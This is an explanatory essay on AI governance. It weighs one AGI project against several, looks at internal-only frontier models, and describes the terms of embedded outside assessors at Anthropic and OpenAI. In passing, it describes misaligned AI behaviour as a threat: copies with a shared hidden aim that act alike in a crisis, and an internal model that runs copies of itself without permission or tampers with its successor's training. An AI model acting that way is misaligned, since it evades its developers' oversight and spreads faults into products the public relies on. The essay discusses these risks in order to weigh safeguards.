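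Rivals can also expose a bad system, which Forethought considers one of the main reasons to have several projects. This works only if the rivals are capable enough to recognise the problem, so having many companies provides little protection if one is years ahead of the others. 80,000 Hours warns that outsiders may find it very hard to detect a secret loyalty if one company has much more sophisticated AI than everyone else.

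Forethought suggests limiting such a lead by requiring the leading company to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. The rivals would then stay close enough to keep the leader in check. But each sale would also give a copy of a strong model to another company's staff and to anyone who hacked that company.

*Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* argues that when billions of users direct AI systems to different ends, the systems seem unlikely to merge into a single agent that takes over the world, even if a few companies developed them all. But this assumes the systems keep following their users' directions. Copies with the same hidden aim could follow different instructions for years and still act alike in a crisis. Spreading control among users therefore helps a great deal against a person who wants too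 much power, but less against a flaw in the weights the copies share.

Competition also gives ordinary people some power, because companies with rivals have to sell good AI at a reasonable price to survive. A single project wouldn't face this pressure. Its founders could let many companies adapt and sell its models, and could ban the project from political lobbying or investing in the media. But Forethought asks what would stop the project from ignoring such rules once it had become enormously powerful. A government could also repeal them.

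Concentrated power might stop a society from learning, just as Hedden and Raghavan fear a shared ranking would stop employers from discovering good candidates. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. If many groups hold power, some may try something better and others can copy it.

80,000 Hours considers it possible that a completely secure ruler would have less reason to repress anyone and could let everybody live in great comfort. It doesn't find this argument compelling, because rulers also act from spite or fanaticism and nobody could correct them.

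*Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, a report that Vance-Law and Bligen published with the Decentralization Research Center in October 2026, provides the most optimistic evidence that many systems are possible. They interviewed 36 people who build or study alternatives and mapped nearly 30 working systems, institutions and standards. They found that chip manufacturing and the largest training runs remain concentrated, but that working alternatives exist everywhere else and don't depend on matching the strongest models.

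That last finding matters for concentration risk because a substitute only has to do the essential part of a job. Mozilla describes East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone. The model works without a signal, so an outage at a large provider wouldn't affect them.

The fact that such systems exist doesn't show that they could take over processing a bank's payments or setting a hospital's doses, and people who build alternatives have a reason to judge them favorably. Vance-Law and Bligen also found that most of these projects fall outside the safety debate about a few leading systems. A leaf scanner makes a farmer less dependent, but it does nothing about an escaped model or a company that uses a model to seize power.

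### Forethought's tentative verdict

Forethought concludes that it is very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad, and that anyone very confident it would be good is mistaken. Its best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

That guess rests partly on the view that misaligned AI is less than 10% likely to cause a disaster, which the note acknowledges is lower than many people's estimates. In the invented model, this corresponds to a high chance that control works, in which case many systems are safer. A reader who puts the chance of failure at 50% could accept nearly all of the note's reasoning and still prefer one project.

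Forethought also thinks that getting a good version of either arrangement matters more than choosing between one project and several. A single project could be accountable or tyrannical, and regulators could govern several projects well or badly. Either arrangement needs a competent government to work well, so a country that can't regulate five companies would probably also run one project badly.

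Development costs may limit how many AGI projects can exist. Suppose AGI earns €100 billion a year in total and each project costs €40 billion a year. Two projects could split the income and still make a profit, but with three, each would earn about €33 billion and lose money. If the cost per project rises to €60 billion, only one can survive without a subsidy. Forethought uses similar reasoning to argue that rising costs favour fewer projects, but not necessarily just one.

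Gahntz (2026) argues in *Who Wins AI?* that the market could still develop in several ways. If capable models become cheap to build and interchangeable, many companies may sell them, as with generic medicines. If they are interchangeable but expensive to build, a few giants may sell them, as with oil. If costs fall but models specialise, different companies would lead in different fields. Governments that plan only for few systems or only for many could therefore be wrong.

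### Keeping the strongest models inside

AI companies now face a version of this choice. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and that many employees no longer believe the strongest can be released safely. Staff are debating whether to keep future leading models for internal use only, and some think the companies should stop training new models altogether.

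Keeping a model inside the company that built it reduces some of these risks. Hospitals and banks can't come to depend on it, so the company can stop it without harming customers, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face incident. Criminals can't rent it. Rare faults would also show up less often, because an internal model does far fewer tasks than a public one.

But a single failure inside the company may be far more serious, because an internal agent may have access to research code, training data and the company's servers. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deceptive behaviour, warns in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe risks may arise in internal use, long before a release, as the Hugging Face incident did. A misaligned model might run copies of itself without permission, or tamper with the training of its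 successor.

The company might release that successor. An internal model that no customer has used could therefore be the common cause of faults in many public products, especially if it writes their training data.

Responding to Mills, an Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility begins in training, and that it may slow down or hold back even if that hurts the company. OpenAI's spokesperson said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's reply addresses the risk of accidents, but neither reply addresses how much power an internal-only model might give its owner.

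This second problem grows as the company gets better at controlling its models. While the strongest models remain hard to control, withholding them prevents misuse and keeps the public from relying on them. Once the company can control them, withholding them gives a few executives sole use of AI systems that are the best researchers, programmers and strategists available. 80,000 Hours lists limited access to the best systems among the conditions that could let a small group pull ahead of everyone else. Some employees told Mills that they already fear executives will put profit before safety.

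One proposed compromise is to release products for particular fields, such as science or business, without giving customers general access to the model. This would share more of the benefits and make some kinds of misuse harder. But customers could again become dependent on a model, and they could test this one only through a narrow product.

Withholding a model that its developer can't control is sensible as a temporary measure but much harder to defend as a permanent policy, because the public would have to trust the developer's own account of how safe the model was and how the developer was using it.

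### Few developers with outside assessors

Placing outsiders inside the company is one way to reduce this reliance on trust. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of assessors lasting access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first team, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models.

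The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their published conclusions but can require them to remove some sensitive information.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, tested this arrangement. The assessors examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, though they were allowed to report that it had done so.

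Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. With several developers, then, the public may have to accept assessors' conclusions without seeing much of the evidence. A sole developer would have fewer rivals to hide such information from, but less reason to seek the public's trust.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is socially close to the companies it assesses, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The comparison with bank supervisors is especially weak on authority, because a supervisor can order a bank to change, while METR can only publish its findings. Publishing still puts some pressure on a company, which would have to explain itself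 if it expelled its assessors after a bad report.

OpenAI made narrower agreements in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares the terms for two of them with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| Assessor and developer | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with access like an employee's | Anthropic can require some redactions |
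| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, covering training, tests and internal use | OpenAI can request redactions, and must confirm anything the assessors learn only from its employees |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models |

The last restriction matters most for the debate about internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that its staff will examine at least one internal-only model, but the public report will cover only released ones. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If OpenAI kept more of its strongest models internal, the public would learn less from reports under these terms about the models that worry its employees most. Apollo Research's terms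 are broader. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists internal use among the areas Apollo will examine and says Apollo may explain publicly what limited its work.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics say the company's safety programme falls well short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The article quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of an AI safety research group, who points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo Research's staff must also involve OpenAI before having a substantial conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Such conversations matter because employees can reveal problems that assessors didn't know to look for.

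OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to do this voluntarily, but agrees that it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise.

An assessor that works with several companies could notice the same flaw in rival models, a problem that the rules described earlier largely miss. METR, for example, has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* it examined several developers' best internal models on a schedule that didn't depend on releases. However, confidentiality may prevent such an assessor from telling one company what it has learned at another.

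But a shared assessor can become a common cause of failure, because a method that misses a flaw at one developer will probably miss it at the others. Developers might therefore share one assessor, so that results can be compared, while each also uses a second one with different methods.

### Dividing the controls

Governments could also divide up the work of a single project. Forethought suggests limiting the project to training base models and testing their safety, and requiring it to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would spread power and access but do little to reduce concentration risk, because every product would still use the same base model.

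Conversely, the same note suggests that several projects could stay separate but would need a central body's approval before training any much more capable AI. This would keep some variety between the systems and could slow a race. But the central body would hold considerable power, and a mistake in its approval tests could let the same flaw through in every project.

A third proposal is for governments to build AGI together. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores this idea in papers it describes as more like work in progress. Shared ownership could make it harder for any one government to abuse the technology, provided the voting rules are good.

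Those rules could treat directing the system differently from stopping it. Suppose five governments share control, and each has an independent 10% chance of agreeing to some abuse. If three must agree before the system acts, the chance that the abuse goes ahead is less than 1%. The same rule would be dangerous for an emergency stop, because three governments might not agree quickly enough.

If any one of the five governments can stop the system, and each has a 70% chance of recognising a real emergency, at least one will act 99.8% of the time. But if each also has a 2% chance a year of stopping the system needlessly, the chance of at least one needless stop is about 10% a year. People could accept that only while little depended on the system.
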